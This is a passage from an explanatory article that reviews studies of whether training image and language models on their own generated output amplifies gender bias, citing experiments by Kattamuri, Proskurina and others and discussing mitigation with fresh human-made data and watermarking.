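The experiment also covered only one round, and the new models matched or described pictures instead of generating them. It is evidence that generated pictures don't always increase bias, but it doesn't test whether bias builds up over several generations of models.

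Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, did study repeated rounds, and found that training on earlier models' outputs can reduce both fairness and the representation of minorities. Neither study tested Bloomberg's warning directly, which would require repeatedly training an image generator on its own pictures of workers and counting the women. Released models offer only weak evidence, because although the share of men fell between Stable Diffusion XL and 3 Medium in the comparison described earlier, the developers changed much more than the proportion of generated pictures in the training data.

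### Training on generated text

A newer experiment with a language model also gave mixed results. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) had a small Google model write new instructions based on its own earlier ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They started from sets of instructions with low, medium and high bias. An embedding-based bias score rose from 0.080 to 0.109 for the low-bias set and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 for the high-bias set.

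Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that the text moves towards a level of bias typical of the model, between 0.11 and 0.13. The scores did move in that direction, but 0.203 is still far from that range, so three rounds were too few to show that the scores would meet. A second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of jobs and pronouns, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 in the low-bias set and hardly changed in the high-bias set.

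In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small version of Qwen, an open language model, on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, and they retrained it on those for five rounds. To measure bias, they compared how accurately it identified the professions of men and of women from real biographies. The gap score, which is higher when the difference is larger, was 13.18 before the retraining.

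| Starting point for each round | How the model wrote biographies | Highest gap | Gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous round's model | Continuing the opening words of real ones | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| The previous round's model | Imitating three real examples | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| The same early model every time | Continuing the opening words of real ones | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| The same early model every time | Imitating three real examples | 19.66 | 18.90 |

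The gap was above 13.18 after every round in all four set-ups, which supports Proskurina and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic text increased the bias. But the gap didn't grow steadily. In the third set-up, it jumped to 17.51 in the first round and then stayed near or below that level for most of the test. In the second, it returned almost to its starting value.

That last result probably doesn't mean the model became fairer. Its accuracy at identifying professions fell from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell to about 25%, which is what random guessing would give. Other measures of bias also gave conflicting results. In the first set-up, one stereotype score doubled, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences fell slightly. The model is tiny compared with those behind commercial chatbots, and Proskurina and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave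 differently.

Fresh human-made data seems to be the most reliable protection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes proofs that repeated training remains stable if each round includes enough human-made data, much as the photographs limited the skew in the engineers example. Developers first need to be able to distinguish human-made data from model output. According to Taori and Hashimoto, Google researchers started watermarking their translation model's output because they worried that the model would end up training on its own translations.
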